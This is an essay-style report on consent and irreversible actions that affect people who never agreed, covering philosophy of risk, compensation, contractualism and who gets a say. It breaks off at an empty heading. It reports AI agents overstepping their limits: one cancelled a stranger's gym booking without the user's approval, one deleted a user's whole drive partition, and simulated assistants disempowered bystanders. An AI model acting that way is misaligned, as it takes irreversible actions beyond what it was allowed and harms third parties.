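# Whose consent is needed for irreversible actions that affect people who never agreed

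## What makes an action irreversible, and what does consent change?

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take more money, effort or time than anyone will in practice spend. Consent is a person's agreement that makes it permissible for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong them. Both ideas matter when an irreversible action affects people who never agreed to it, as can happen in medical research, environmental law, decisions about what to leave to later generations and, more recently, the design of AI systems. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that lists irreversibility and consent among the factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves.

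This report relies mostly on three cases. In the first, a traveller asks an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools rather than only answering questions) for a seat on a full flight. The agent finds that the airline's system lets it cancel other people's reservations, cancels a stranger's, and books the seat. In the second, a state sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. This is called solar geoengineering, and it changes the weather in every country. In the third, a company builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work.

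A case much like the cancelled booking has already happened. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) describes an Australian named Andrew who was using an agent called OpenClaw to book gym classes. He was fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the gym's system didn't check who was cancelling whose reservation, and tested this by cancelling the place of the person who was first. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, noted in its advice on the incident (ASD, 2026) that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not reverse it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) observes that whoever was removed from the list had nothing to do with Andrew, his agent or what he had asked for.

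### Degrees and kinds of irreversibility

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that deals with choosing sequences of actions, first defined an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that came before it. This yes-or-no definition treats an action that takes a minute to undo the same as one that takes four centuries. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool use by AI agents, describes how later work treated reversibility as a matter of degree.

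In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) comes to much the same view from environmental law. The cost of reversing an effect matters more than whether people can reverse it. People can pay to regrow a felled forest, but they cannot bring back 200 people killed by a year of air pollution.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is trying to undo it, and when. Gym staff could presumably have put the removed member back on the list, even though the agent could not. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) includes a formal condition for exact restoration that the actor must already be able to write the old state back without another person's help. An airline can quickly reinstate a passenger the day before departure, but not once the plane has left.

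An action can be hard to undo for different reasons, and sometimes undoing it is physically impossible. Death is the obvious example, and destroyed data can come close. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing the cache of a single project, deleted the user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the data largely failed.

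In other cases people could undo the effect, but nobody will pay what it costs. International law recognises both obstacles. Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state that has committed a wrongful act must re-establish the earlier situation unless this is "materially impossible" or imposes "a burden out of all proportion" to the benefit of restoring things instead of paying compensation. Somebody has to judge whether the burden is disproportionate, whereas whether restoration is possible depends on physical facts. If the party who would have to pay makes that judgement, restoration may count as too costly only because the people living with the damage had no say in the calculation.

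People can undo an effect and still leave those who suffered it worse off. An airline may find a bumped passenger a seat the next morning, but the passenger will still have missed a funeral the day before. Felix Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, gives the example of a stand of trees beside the Thames near Oxford, whose felling the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned. People have since replanted the trees twice, and majestic poplars stand there now, but nobody can ask Hopkins whether that makes up for the loss. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also notes that outsiders may never know whether a repair is enough. That is a reason to ask the people affected beforehand, since they may be the only ones who can tell.

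The larger cases become harder to reverse over time. Geoengineering is partly reversible, because the particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two once spraying stops, but a harvest that failed in the meantime is still lost. After decades of spraying, a sudden stop would also let the masked warming return quickly. A company can delete a superintelligence while it still controls every copy, but perhaps nobody can once the company has lost that control.

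### Sunstein's two conceptions

In one sense every act is irreversible, because time runs one way. In Sunstein's example, a man who plays tennis in the afternoon instead of working can't get those hours back. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough.

So permanence alone cannot be what worries people. The change also has to be for the worse and large enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody thinks it calls for a special principle. Irreversibility could be treated simply as something that makes a serious harm more serious, but Sunstein thinks the word can have a more specific meaning, and he separates two ideas.

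The first is the loss of options. When important information is missing and may arrive later, it is worth giving something up to keep a choice open. The benefit of keeping it open, called option value, is the basis of the economics of waiting. For example, people who are unsure whether they want another child may go to a lot of trouble to keep that possibility. On this conception, an irreversible step is bad because it removes the chance to use what people may learn later.

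The other idea is the loss of something incommensurable, meaning something people do not value on the same scale as money or other goods. Examples include a species and a wild river, which an artificial watercourse in the same valley would not replace for those who cared about the river's history. Sunstein does not take this to mean that such things are infinitely valuable, since people trade them off all the time and will pay only so much to protect a beach or even to keep up a friendship. He means that the loss remains however much money is paid in compensation.

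A loss can be irreversible under one conception but not the other. Sunstein thinks option value fits climate change best and incommensurability fits extinction. If a decision maker knew for certain that a dam would wipe out a species, there would be nothing to learn by waiting, but the loss would still be irreversible. Option value gives more guidance because it supports a premium for staying flexible, which can be calculated at least in principle. Incommensurability provides no such rule, and Sunstein admits that it is hard to put into practice.

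Neither conception works as a simple veto, because every option often carries irreversible losses. Cutting fossil fuel use may push a country towards nuclear power, which has lasting dangers, and money spent on new equipment cannot be recovered. Refusing to cool the planet could let species die out that cooling would have saved. If irreversibility alone required everyone's agreement, both acting and holding back might require it, which would leave no permissible option.

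The other complication is that, as Sunstein warns, the burden of preserving "our" flexibility may fall mostly on those least able to bear it. A correct total of everyone's options doesn't justify the loss to a person whose options were sacrificed to preserve someone else's. Whether that person consented bears on whether the loss is justified.

### What consent does

Massimo Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, begins with someone who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a car. The borrower had a duty not to take the car, and the owner releases them from it by agreeing. This consent changes whether the driving wrongs the owner, but not the driving itself. Heidi Hurd, in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book on consent in criminal law, says the same power turns a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a football game.

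Consent waives only the claims of the person who gives it. A car's owner can waive their own claim by agreeing to lend the car, but lending it may still be wrong all things considered, for instance if it leaves the family stranded for a trivial trip. A traveller who tells an agent to do whatever it takes has not waived any claim held by the stranger in the seat. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the general point that, with AI agents, the person who grants permission and the person who needs a remedy are often different.

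Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or whether the person must also communicate it. On both accounts, the change consent makes has to start with the person who holds the right, and the actor's good intentions cannot produce it. Renzo holds that consent is defective if someone has privately agreed but the actor pays no attention to whether they have. The actor has then done what the person wanted only by luck, without respecting their say, and may still owe them an apology, an explanation or compensation.

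All this assumes that the people affected have a claim to waive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that governments change traffic rules, which changes how many people die on the roads, and no one thinks each citizen must agree. A car owner plainly has a claim over the car, but it is much less clear whether a farmer has a similar claim against another state altering the rainfall. A good part of the dispute over large irreversible actions is about whether people have such claims.

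### When consent is valid

Medicine has the most detailed conditions for valid consent. The person needs adequate information, which courts and ethicists have judged by what professionals usually disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. The last standard is the most respectful, but it is unworkable for decisions that affect a whole planet. The person must also be competent, meaning able to make the decision.

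Consent must also be free from pressure. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are, or should be, unless they consent.

A real chance to refuse is harder to define. Suppose a poor patient can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some ethicists call the patient's consent involuntary because no decent alternative exists. But the same reasoning would invalidate the consent of a rich patient who must take an unpleasant drug or die, and it would be absurd to withhold the drug on that ground. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is that consent fails when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a robber's does. By that test, an airline gets valid consent when it pays a volunteer to give up a seat, but a state does not when it asks villagers to approve spraying that it will carry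 out regardless. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh (2022) counts having no practical choice but to agree among the main pitfalls of consent in computing, where people are routinely asked to consent when they install a program or visit a website.

Participants in medical research can withdraw at any point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be unable to waive their right not to enter a trial they cannot leave. People can validly consent to irreversible actions, such as amputations, but they cannot undo the action by changing their minds afterwards, so its justification depends entirely on their initial consent. This fits the general pattern in medicine that riskier, more momentous and more controversial interventions need more robust consent.

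The information condition faces a further problem when nobody has the information. Sunstein, following the economist Frank Knight, distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A surgeon with a thousand past operations on record can quote a complication rate, but no such record exists for a first superintelligence. This kind of ignorance does not by itself invalidate consent, since bioethicists generally accept that volunteers can agree to an early trial whose side effects are not yet known. But those volunteers know that the side effects are unknown, and they consent only for themselves.

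### Four groups who have not agreed

People who have not consented can be in very different positions. Those who have refused are in the strongest, because a refusal has to meet fewer conditions to be valid than an agreement does. Doctors may not strap a competent adult to a bed for a beneficial operation, even if the patient is refusing because of a simple misunderstanding of the facts, although the same misunderstanding would invalidate the patient's consent. This may not carry over fully from a patient's body to the shared atmosphere, since smokers' objections do not block a law against smoking in bars.

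Others had no chance to refuse because nobody asked them, such as the stranger on the flight or anyone who happens to be near somebody else's AI assistant. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses simple simulated grid worlds in which an assistant works for one user while a bystander shares the space. Depending on the set-up, the assistant reduced the bystander's ability to act in between 27% and 96% of the worlds, although it was not designed with any ill intent. These figures don't estimate how often this happens in real life, but they show that ordinary helpfulness can cause the harm. If a refusal counts for more than silence, an actor who expects a refusal also has a reason never to ask. Some writers would treat people who were not asked as having given implied consent, based on what they have accepted before.

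A third group, which includes unconscious patients and small children, has interests now but cannot give valid consent. Doctors turn to an earlier written directive or to a proxy. In an emergency with neither, they rely on hypothetical consent, a judgement about what the patient would have said. Critics say that calling this consent is a fiction. Still, the judgement is about a particular person and can be right or wrong about them.

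People not yet born cannot consent, and they have left no directive or past behaviour from which to infer what they would want. A large enough decision may also change which people come to exist. In *Irreversible Choices and Future Generations' Rights*, the legal philosopher Gianluigi Palombella (2023) argues that the living are still responsible for harming them, just as someone who sets a bomb to go off in thirty years is responsible for the children it hits, even if they did not exist when the timer started. Cancelling a booking would hardly affect future people, but superintelligence or decades of geoengineering would affect them, as well as everyone alive who refused, could not answer or was never asked.

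## When may a risk be imposed on people who have not agreed?

Most people expose strangers to small risks every day without asking them. A driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and air passengers pay for flights that very occasionally drop parts on someone below. Yet the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed by others to risks of harm, which stands unless something overrides it. On this view, anyone who imposes a significant risk without consent acts wrongly unless they can justify it.

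A right not to be put at risk without consent would stop almost everything if it had no exceptions. A resident could veto a neighbour's driving, and the neighbour could veto the resident's coal fire because the smoke endangers health. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Klaus Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, agrees that an unqualified right would demand drastic limits on freedom, but adds that nobody who takes rights seriously can treat imposing risks as generally unobjectionable. According to David McCarthy in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, a theory has to explain why some risks require the exposed person's consent and others do not, and why the person who imposed the risk at least sometimes owes compensation if harm follows.

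Steigleder discusses an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry that a risk is not itself a harm. Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe a toxin at work will develop a lung disease. Each man either has the bodily traits that lead to the disease or lacks them, so the 25% describes the group and the limits of our knowledge, not any one man's condition. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a person's rights before any harm occurs, because people also have an interest in the security of the things they care about. That seems right, at least for irreversible harms, because a complaint that could be made only after the harm would come too late to protect the victim.

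Another answer is to ignore risks below a set probability. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) objects that people who believe in natural rights think stealing even a penny or a pin violates them. Since they recognise no minimum size for harms that are certain to happen, it is hard to see how they could find a principled minimum probability for harms that might not. He also compares mining and running trains with forcing a passer-by to play Russian roulette. With enough empty chambers, the gun is no more dangerous than the trains, but people forbid the game and allow the trains because trains are useful. So the probability of harm alone cannot determine which risks may be imposed.

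### Compensation

Nozick describes rights as boundaries around a person, and asks why people may not cross a boundary whenever they pay full compensation, meaning just enough to leave the victim no worse off. One of his answers is that full compensation leaves the whole gain from the exchange with the person who crossed the boundary, whereas the victim would usually get more by bargaining beforehand. The only reliable way to find out what the victim would have accepted is to negotiate.

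His other main answer is fear. He imagines telling someone that their arm may be broken in the next month, and that they will get $2,000 if it is broken. Even if $2,000 fully covers the injury, the person will spend the month jumping at noises. Many people who are never attacked will also be afraid, and nobody compensates them for that fear. Someone told that their car may be taken, with full compensation, would not spend the month in dread.

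Nozick would permit some acts that cross the boundary of another person's rights without prior consent, provided that people do not fear such acts and the actor compensates the victim afterwards. This applies in some cases where nobody can identify the victim in advance, or where finding and asking them would cost more than a very useful act is worth. He admits that he has no precise principle for saying which cases these are.

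Nozick lists three possible policies for a risky act. Society could forbid it, permit it if the actor pays those who are actually harmed, or permit it if the actor pays everyone exposed to the risk. Paying only those harmed is much cheaper to administer, but it fails when the harm is death, because the victim can't be paid. Nozick suggests that paying everyone exposed may then be the next best policy. He also describes a market in which living people sell the right to any payment due on their death. If the payment were $5 million and the chance of death one in a million, a company would pay at most $5 for that right. Each seller gains a little while alive, but Nozick concedes that the person who dies has not been fully compensated.

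So his approach fails for the worst irreversible harms. He accepts that if nobody can compensate for an injury, a rule that allows the act only with compensation amounts to a ban. But if the same injury is a small risk to each person in a crowd, the rule allows the act for a few dollars each, although somebody in the crowd may still die. He also asks how an actor can know in advance that they will be able to pay the compensation. No company could pay for the damage if a superintelligence killed a large part of humanity.

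The appeal to fear also has problems. Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, calls Nozick's principles of risk and compensation highly dubious, and is especially worried that they let people prohibit risky procedures out of fear. Nozick himself wonders whether people who grew up among random attacks would stop fearing them. If they would, fear is a poor guide to which risks need consent. An unfamiliar harm that builds up over decades may also frighten nobody until it is too late to reverse.

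### Rights that give way

Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. Steigleder uses this distinction to explain why someone may take another person's property to save a life. The owner still has a right to the property, which the rescuer infringes but does not violate, because the infringement is justified.

Thomson also imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She held that turning it on was permissible, but also that she ought not to have caused the death. These claims are hard to reconcile if leaving the stove off was the only way to avoid the death. Yet both claims match what people often feel after an accident, that nobody acted badly but the victim suffered something nobody had a right to do to them.

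Thomson holds that whether someone did what they ought not to have done depends on how the facts turn out. The philosopher John Oberdiek rejects this view, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have had, and expects the actor to take reasonable care in gathering that evidence. This standard is more useful to someone who still has to decide. For an irreversible act, it also implies a duty to investigate first, since learning the facts afterwards will not help the victim.

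Thomson's distinction may clear someone of blame for a permanent harm without giving the victim anything. Someone who takes a neighbour's car to reach a hospital can return it, apologise and pay for the fuel, but if the neighbour has died, the most important of these amends can never be made. Steigleder thinks that a more important right can take priority over a less important one, but that nobody may sacrifice one person for another, or even for a large number of others. He also thinks that people have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much. This would explain why people may drive. It is much harder to argue that a general ban on building superintelligence would restrict anyone's freedom in the same way, since hardly anyone will ever be in a position to build one.

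### A fair system of risks

Hansson looks for conditions under which others may override a person's right not to be exposed to risk. Professional risk analysts usually add up the expected harms and benefits, and accept a risk if the total benefits are larger. Hansson tests this method with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send in the repairman and ten if they release the gas. Even so, Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to a single individual.

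He then builds a rule in stages. Requiring that every risk bring a greater benefit to the person who bears it would respect individuals, but would also bring back the paralysis, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's driving. Considering the practice of driving instead of a single trip helps, because if everyone may drive, each person accepts a risk from the others and gets the same freedom in return. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone who lives beside a factory may use the products of a distant one, whose neighbours use what the nearby factory makes.

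A system could benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in safety and gets most of the gains. His final rule therefore allows a person to be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Nozick discusses a similar idea from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, that people would willingly join a pool in which each may impose normal risks of death on the others.

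This deals with death better than compensation does, because the benefit can come before the harm. A woman who dies in a road accident at sixty has had decades of use from roads, deliveries and ambulances. A child who dies at three has had very little, which is Nozick's objection to Fried's pool. The child does not benefit from every adult having once run the same risk.

Large one-off actions fit the rule less well. When a state sprays particles into the upper atmosphere, a farmer abroad does not get a matching freedom to change that state's weather. Similarly, people will not take turns building the first superintelligence. A defender could say that these projects belong to a wider exchange of risks and benefits between countries, but then the justification depends almost entirely on whether that exchange is fair, and Hansson calls his rule a preliminary proposal that still needs specifying.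 A society can also lower a speed limit after seeing the accident figures, so the people who bear the risk can keep renegotiating its terms. They can't do this after an irreversible step, a difference Hansson doesn't discuss.

### Explicit, implied and hypothetical consent

Douglas MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, thinks that arguments from justice, rights or efficiency are unlikely to help much in deciding how safe is safe enough. He finds the consent of the people affected a more promising way to justify risks that a central authority imposes. But nobody can obtain actual consent from very large numbers of people, so he turns to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. He describes three models and warns that the more a model can justify, the more controversial it is.

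In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Pak-Hang Wong compares explicit, implied and hypothetical consent as possible sources of legitimacy for climate policy. Explicit consent has the clearest authority because people actually endorse the decision, which in a sense makes it their own. They have to endorse each decision, since a legitimate institution can still make an illegitimate one. But nobody can ask everyone about a planetary decision, and it is implausible that everyone would say yes. Even scientists don't fully understand what people would be agreeing to, and anyone who refused would have no way to opt out.

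Implied consent also rests on choices people have really made, but in another situation. If workers accept a certain danger in return for higher wages, an official might infer that they accept an equal danger from a new technology. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure of risk to establish that the two dangers are equal. The official must also assume that people's values stay the same over time and are the same at work as elsewhere. Even if all that were true, the experts who made the comparison would in effect decide for everyone else. The inference is weakest for irreversible actions. A miner who takes extra pay for dangerous work can usually quit, so that choice is little evidence of whether the miner would accept a danger that nobody can escape. Similarly, booking a gym class does not imply consent to a stranger's AI agent cancelling the booking, even though everyone who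 books knows that people sometimes lose their places.

Hypothetical consent is the easiest kind to apply to large groups because nobody has to be asked. The decision maker works out what people would agree to under stated conditions, for instance if they were fully rational and did not know which position in society they would occupy. Its authority is much less clear. Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. For example, if an airline takes a seat from a passenger who would have given it up for $500, and then sends the $500, the passenger still has not agreed to sell the seat.

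Cynthia Stark replied in 2000 that hypothetical consent can justify principles without binding people as a promise would. If reasonable people would all accept a rule under fair conditions, their acceptance can be evidence that the rule treats them fairly. Wong describes a remaining difficulty, which is that if hypothetical consent gets its authority from the values built into the fair conditions, a decision maker could appeal to those values directly and leave consent out. People also disagree about the values, so there may be no set of conditions that everyone finds acceptable.

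Even people who agreed on the conditions might disagree about risk, with some wanting the best average outcome and others wanting to guard against the worst. Hansson points out that no one has shown how people who use such different rules would agree, and that if they all used the same rule, that rule would determine the result, not the contract. Having an AI system simulate the bargaining would not avoid this problem, since somebody would still have to choose how the simulated people treat risk.

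Stark's reply seems to me a good defence of using hypothetical consent to test general rules, but it is less helpful when a particular person has said no.

Warren makes the related point about states that hypothetical consent generally matters where people cannot give explicit consent, but is far too weak to override an actual refusal. MacLean's approach is also problematic for irreversible harms to large populations, because it has to rely on guesses about what people would accept. If a guess is wrong, asking them later cannot undo the harm.

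### Scanlon's test

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also concerns what people could accept, but it judges principles by people's reasons to object instead of predicting agreement. Under this theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains the test's two defining restrictions. People may object only on their own behalf, so nobody can add together different people's complaints. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

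Suppose that killing one man, Bob, would spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is that he would die, and the strongest complaint on the other side is one person's discomfort. Killing Bob is wrong however many people would be uncomfortable.

With most risks, unlike in Bob's case, nobody knows who will lose, and contractualists disagree about when to assess the complaints. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before the act, so they discount a possible harm by its improbability. Ex post contractualists look at how people can be expected to end up. If it is almost certain that someone will die, they count that person's complaint as a complaint about death, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

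Take a practice that gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million risk of death and a small benefit. The expected number of deaths is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. Suppose also that the benefit is worth $20 to each person, and that each would accept the risk for any benefit worth more than $10.

On the ex ante reading, everybody's prospects improve by the equivalent of $10. Everybody therefore has a small reason to reject a ban and no reason to reject the practice, so the practice is permissible. On the ex post reading, each of the roughly ten people who will die has a complaint about death, while the strongest complaint against a ban is one person's loss of $20. The benefits total $200 million, but contractualists may not add them up, so the practice is wrong.

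If the harm is the loss of an arm rather than death, and $500,000 would fully compensate for it, as Endörfer supposes, then compensating ten people costs $5 million, or 50 cents for each member of the population. An ex post contractualist can then permit the practice, because the injured no longer have the largest complaint. Irreparable harm therefore has special importance on this view, because money cannot remove the victim's complaint. An ex ante contractualist treats death and injury alike, as possible losses to weigh against a benefit.

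Endörfer thinks the ex ante reading also gets compensation wrong. Paying $500,000 to each injured person and paying 50 cents to everyone beforehand have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer the first scheme. Yet if falling aircraft debris took off a farmer's arm, it would be callous to tell him that his 50 cents had already compensated him. Risk-averse people would prefer the $500,000 after an injury, but Endörfer replies that a somewhat larger advance payment would satisfy them too.

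### Which reading is better?

Jussi Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains a mine. It will seriously injure one of them. You can remove it, but you will catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has a 1% chance of being injured, so the expected harm to each is a tenth of your burden. By ex ante reasoning, you may therefore leave the mine in place, although you know that somebody will be hurt. Reibetanz Moreau argues that not knowing who the victim will be is no reason to discount the victim's complaint.

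Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante reading for a different reason. A rule that selected a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, against their will, could improve everyone's prospects in advance, because most people would gain from the research and very few would be selected. An ex ante contractualist can reply that people may reject some conduct for what it is, whatever the odds. Endörfer accepts that both camps can argue this way, and gives threats to a person's autonomy as an example. But if forcing people into experiments threatens their autonomy, imposing other risks they cannot refuse might do so too, and the ex ante reading would then permit less than it first appeared to.

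A case from Johann Frick is a problem for the ex post reading. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them all one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. Each child who dies will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so the ex post reading favours the first vaccine. Most people would choose the second. Frick adds that a child deciding only for herself could sensibly choose it too, and would have no complaint if she died. Scanlon later adopted the ex ante view.

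The vaccine case is favourable to that view because every child who bears the risk also gets the benefit. Endörfer focuses more on practices that benefit one group and endanger another, such as air travel over the homes of people who never fly. Ex ante contractualists still permit these practices because they give less weight to one person's tiny risk than to another's certain loss of flights. Hansson's rule would forbid them unless the people endangered also gained from some wider system. That seems the better answer when the possible harm is permanent.

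Endörfer defends the ex post reading by arguing that it forbids less than critics suppose. He argues that most harms can be compensated, and that where they can't, contractualists can compare the deaths a practice causes with the deaths it prevents. If speeding ambulances kill one person but save two who would otherwise die on the way to hospital, the second person saved can break the tie. He accepts that a practice should stop if it will kill someone and a ban would impose no comparable burden on anyone, and he suggests that perhaps airlines should not fly over residential areas. Suikkanen seeks an intermediate position that keeps the ex post standpoint but lets people object to the risks they lived under as well as to the harms they suffered.

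For an ex post contractualist, whether a risk may be imposed depends largely on when a death counts as foreseeable. Endörfer gives two tests as if they were equivalent: that each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*, and that the chance of at least one victim is close to one. But the first test can be met when the second is not. If ten million people each face an independent risk of one in ten million, the chance that anyone dies is only about 63%. Either cut-off also encourages people to divide a dangerous practice into parts that will each probably kill nobody. Nozick noticed a similar problem with fear, since many acts that are each too safe to worry anyone can be frightening together.

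Both readings give a stranger result when the deaths would all come at once. Suppose that, instead of ten million independent risks, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a single disaster that kills all ten million people. The expected number of deaths is still ten, and each person's prospects are unchanged, so the ex ante verdict is the same as before. But there is now a 99.9999% chance that nobody dies. By Endörfer's test no death is foreseeable, and an ex post contractualist may discount the harm. The ex post reading, which forbade the risk when it meant ten scattered deaths, could then permit one that might kill ten million people. Hansson gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. Minimising expected deaths works for road safety because there are so many accidents that random variation averages out, which cannot happen with a single event such as a nuclear war. The gravest risks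 from superintelligence are also of this kind, because a single failure could affect everyone.

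## Who is affected enough to have a say?

Before people can vote on an action when a single failure could affect everyone, someone has to decide who the voters are. Another vote can't settle that, because its voters would have to be chosen first. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it for this reason.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. An old-style unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be committed democrats and still disagree about who should decide on a peace treaty. The unionist might want only voters in Northern Ireland, or in the whole United Kingdom, to decide. The nationalist would reject both electorates because they depend on a border the nationalist considers illegitimate.

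Using existing borders to decide who gets a vote doesn't help much. Arrhenius imagines that the US government plans a nuclear test in the atmosphere. The fallout will kill several Americans if the test takes place over Nevada, or several Mexicans if it takes place near the Mexican border. US citizens vote in a referendum and choose the border. If a state's own citizens are always the right electorate, there is nothing wrong with this decision, even though the Mexicans it will kill had no vote.

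The obvious alternative is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to the Roman law maxim that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. Their opening example comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The project gives some places a milder climate and others worse storms. People abroad have no democratic way to influence it, and one country sends soldiers to stop it.

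The best-known version of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl in 1970. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it might extend voting rights across borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in US elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

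### Why the principle spreads to everyone

Robert Goodin showed in 2007 why a say can't be limited to the people whom a decision actually affects. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) sets out his argument and then criticises it. Suppose a council has to put a waste dump beside one of two villages. If only the people whose situation changes may vote, the voters are the residents of whichever village gets the dump, and nobody knows which village that is until the vote is over.

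Both villages should have a say, so the principle has to include people whom the decision could possibly affect. But the council could also have spent the money on a clinic in another country, just as anyone could spend any dollar or hour on people elsewhere. Goodin accepts that, ideally, the world should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Because that is impractical, he wants institutions that come as close to it as they can.

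Lagerspetz replies that people turned to the principle to learn where to draw boundaries, but under Goodin's version there would ideally be none. That version also includes no way to choose a smaller group instead. If a world vote is impractical, a national vote is not automatically the next best option, because the objections to a world vote may also apply to a national one.

Whelan similarly objected that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, answers that the principle can be a sound ideal without being a usable procedure. A utilitarian can likewise think that the best action is the one that maximises well-being without trying to calculate well-being before every choice. On this view, people use the ideal to criticise existing arrangements. For example, Sweden's parliament controlled where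 to build the Barsebäck nuclear plant, and the Danes had hardly any influence, although all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant. That looks like a defect even if nobody can say exactly which Danes should have voted.

As Lagerspetz words it, the principle covers only people whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly. This excludes most of the world from a decision about a waste dump, but it would also exclude people who face a small chance of death, and the worst risks of superintelligence may be of that kind. A better test considers probability and severity together, so that a small chance of dying may count for a lot even though a remote chance of a trivial loss counts for nothing. It should also compare only the options that are realistically available, or the argument about the clinic abroad applies again. Whoever lists those options therefore has much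 power over who counts as affected.

Including too many people is also a problem. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, with a million unaffected people also voting. Goodin thinks this does no harm, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz objects that real voters bring prejudices and trivial interests. Even random votes wouldn't reliably cancel out. If the million voted by coin toss, about one time in six their majority against the affected people would exceed a thousand, enough to defeat them even if they all voted the same way.

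### People subject to the law

A narrower rule gives a say to everyone under a government's authority. Olympe de Gouges relied on this idea during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could be executed, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The rule is practical because a government usually knows whom its laws will bind before it makes them. But it leaves out many of the people whom irreversible actions can harm, including the Danes near Barsebäck and the farmer whose rainfall another state changes.

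Giving a say only to people bound by a law may not keep the electorate small. Arrhenius points out that Sweden's seat belt law binds him even if he never travels by car, because he could be prosecuted if he ever did so without wearing a seat belt. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone in the world, since anyone could go there and break it.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that any single principle can settle who decides. The police may keep an intruder out of someone's flat without giving the intruder a vote. She also discusses Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who may be deeply affected by a woman's choice of husband but have no right to take part in it. She thinks decision makers should usually consider the interests of the people they affect, but that this is different from letting those people decide.

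Valentini tests the principles on her own case. As an Italian living in Britain, she could not vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union or in that year's US presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her, but being excluded from the British vote troubled her more. Letting long-term residents vote in Britain would have been feasible. She had also moved there relying on rights that the referendum might take away.

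This kind of reliance helps with the gym booking case. Andrew, fourth on the waitlist, may have wanted to attend the class as much as the person at the top. But only the person at the top already held that place, under rules both had accepted, and lost it because of the agent's action.

### A say in proportion to stake

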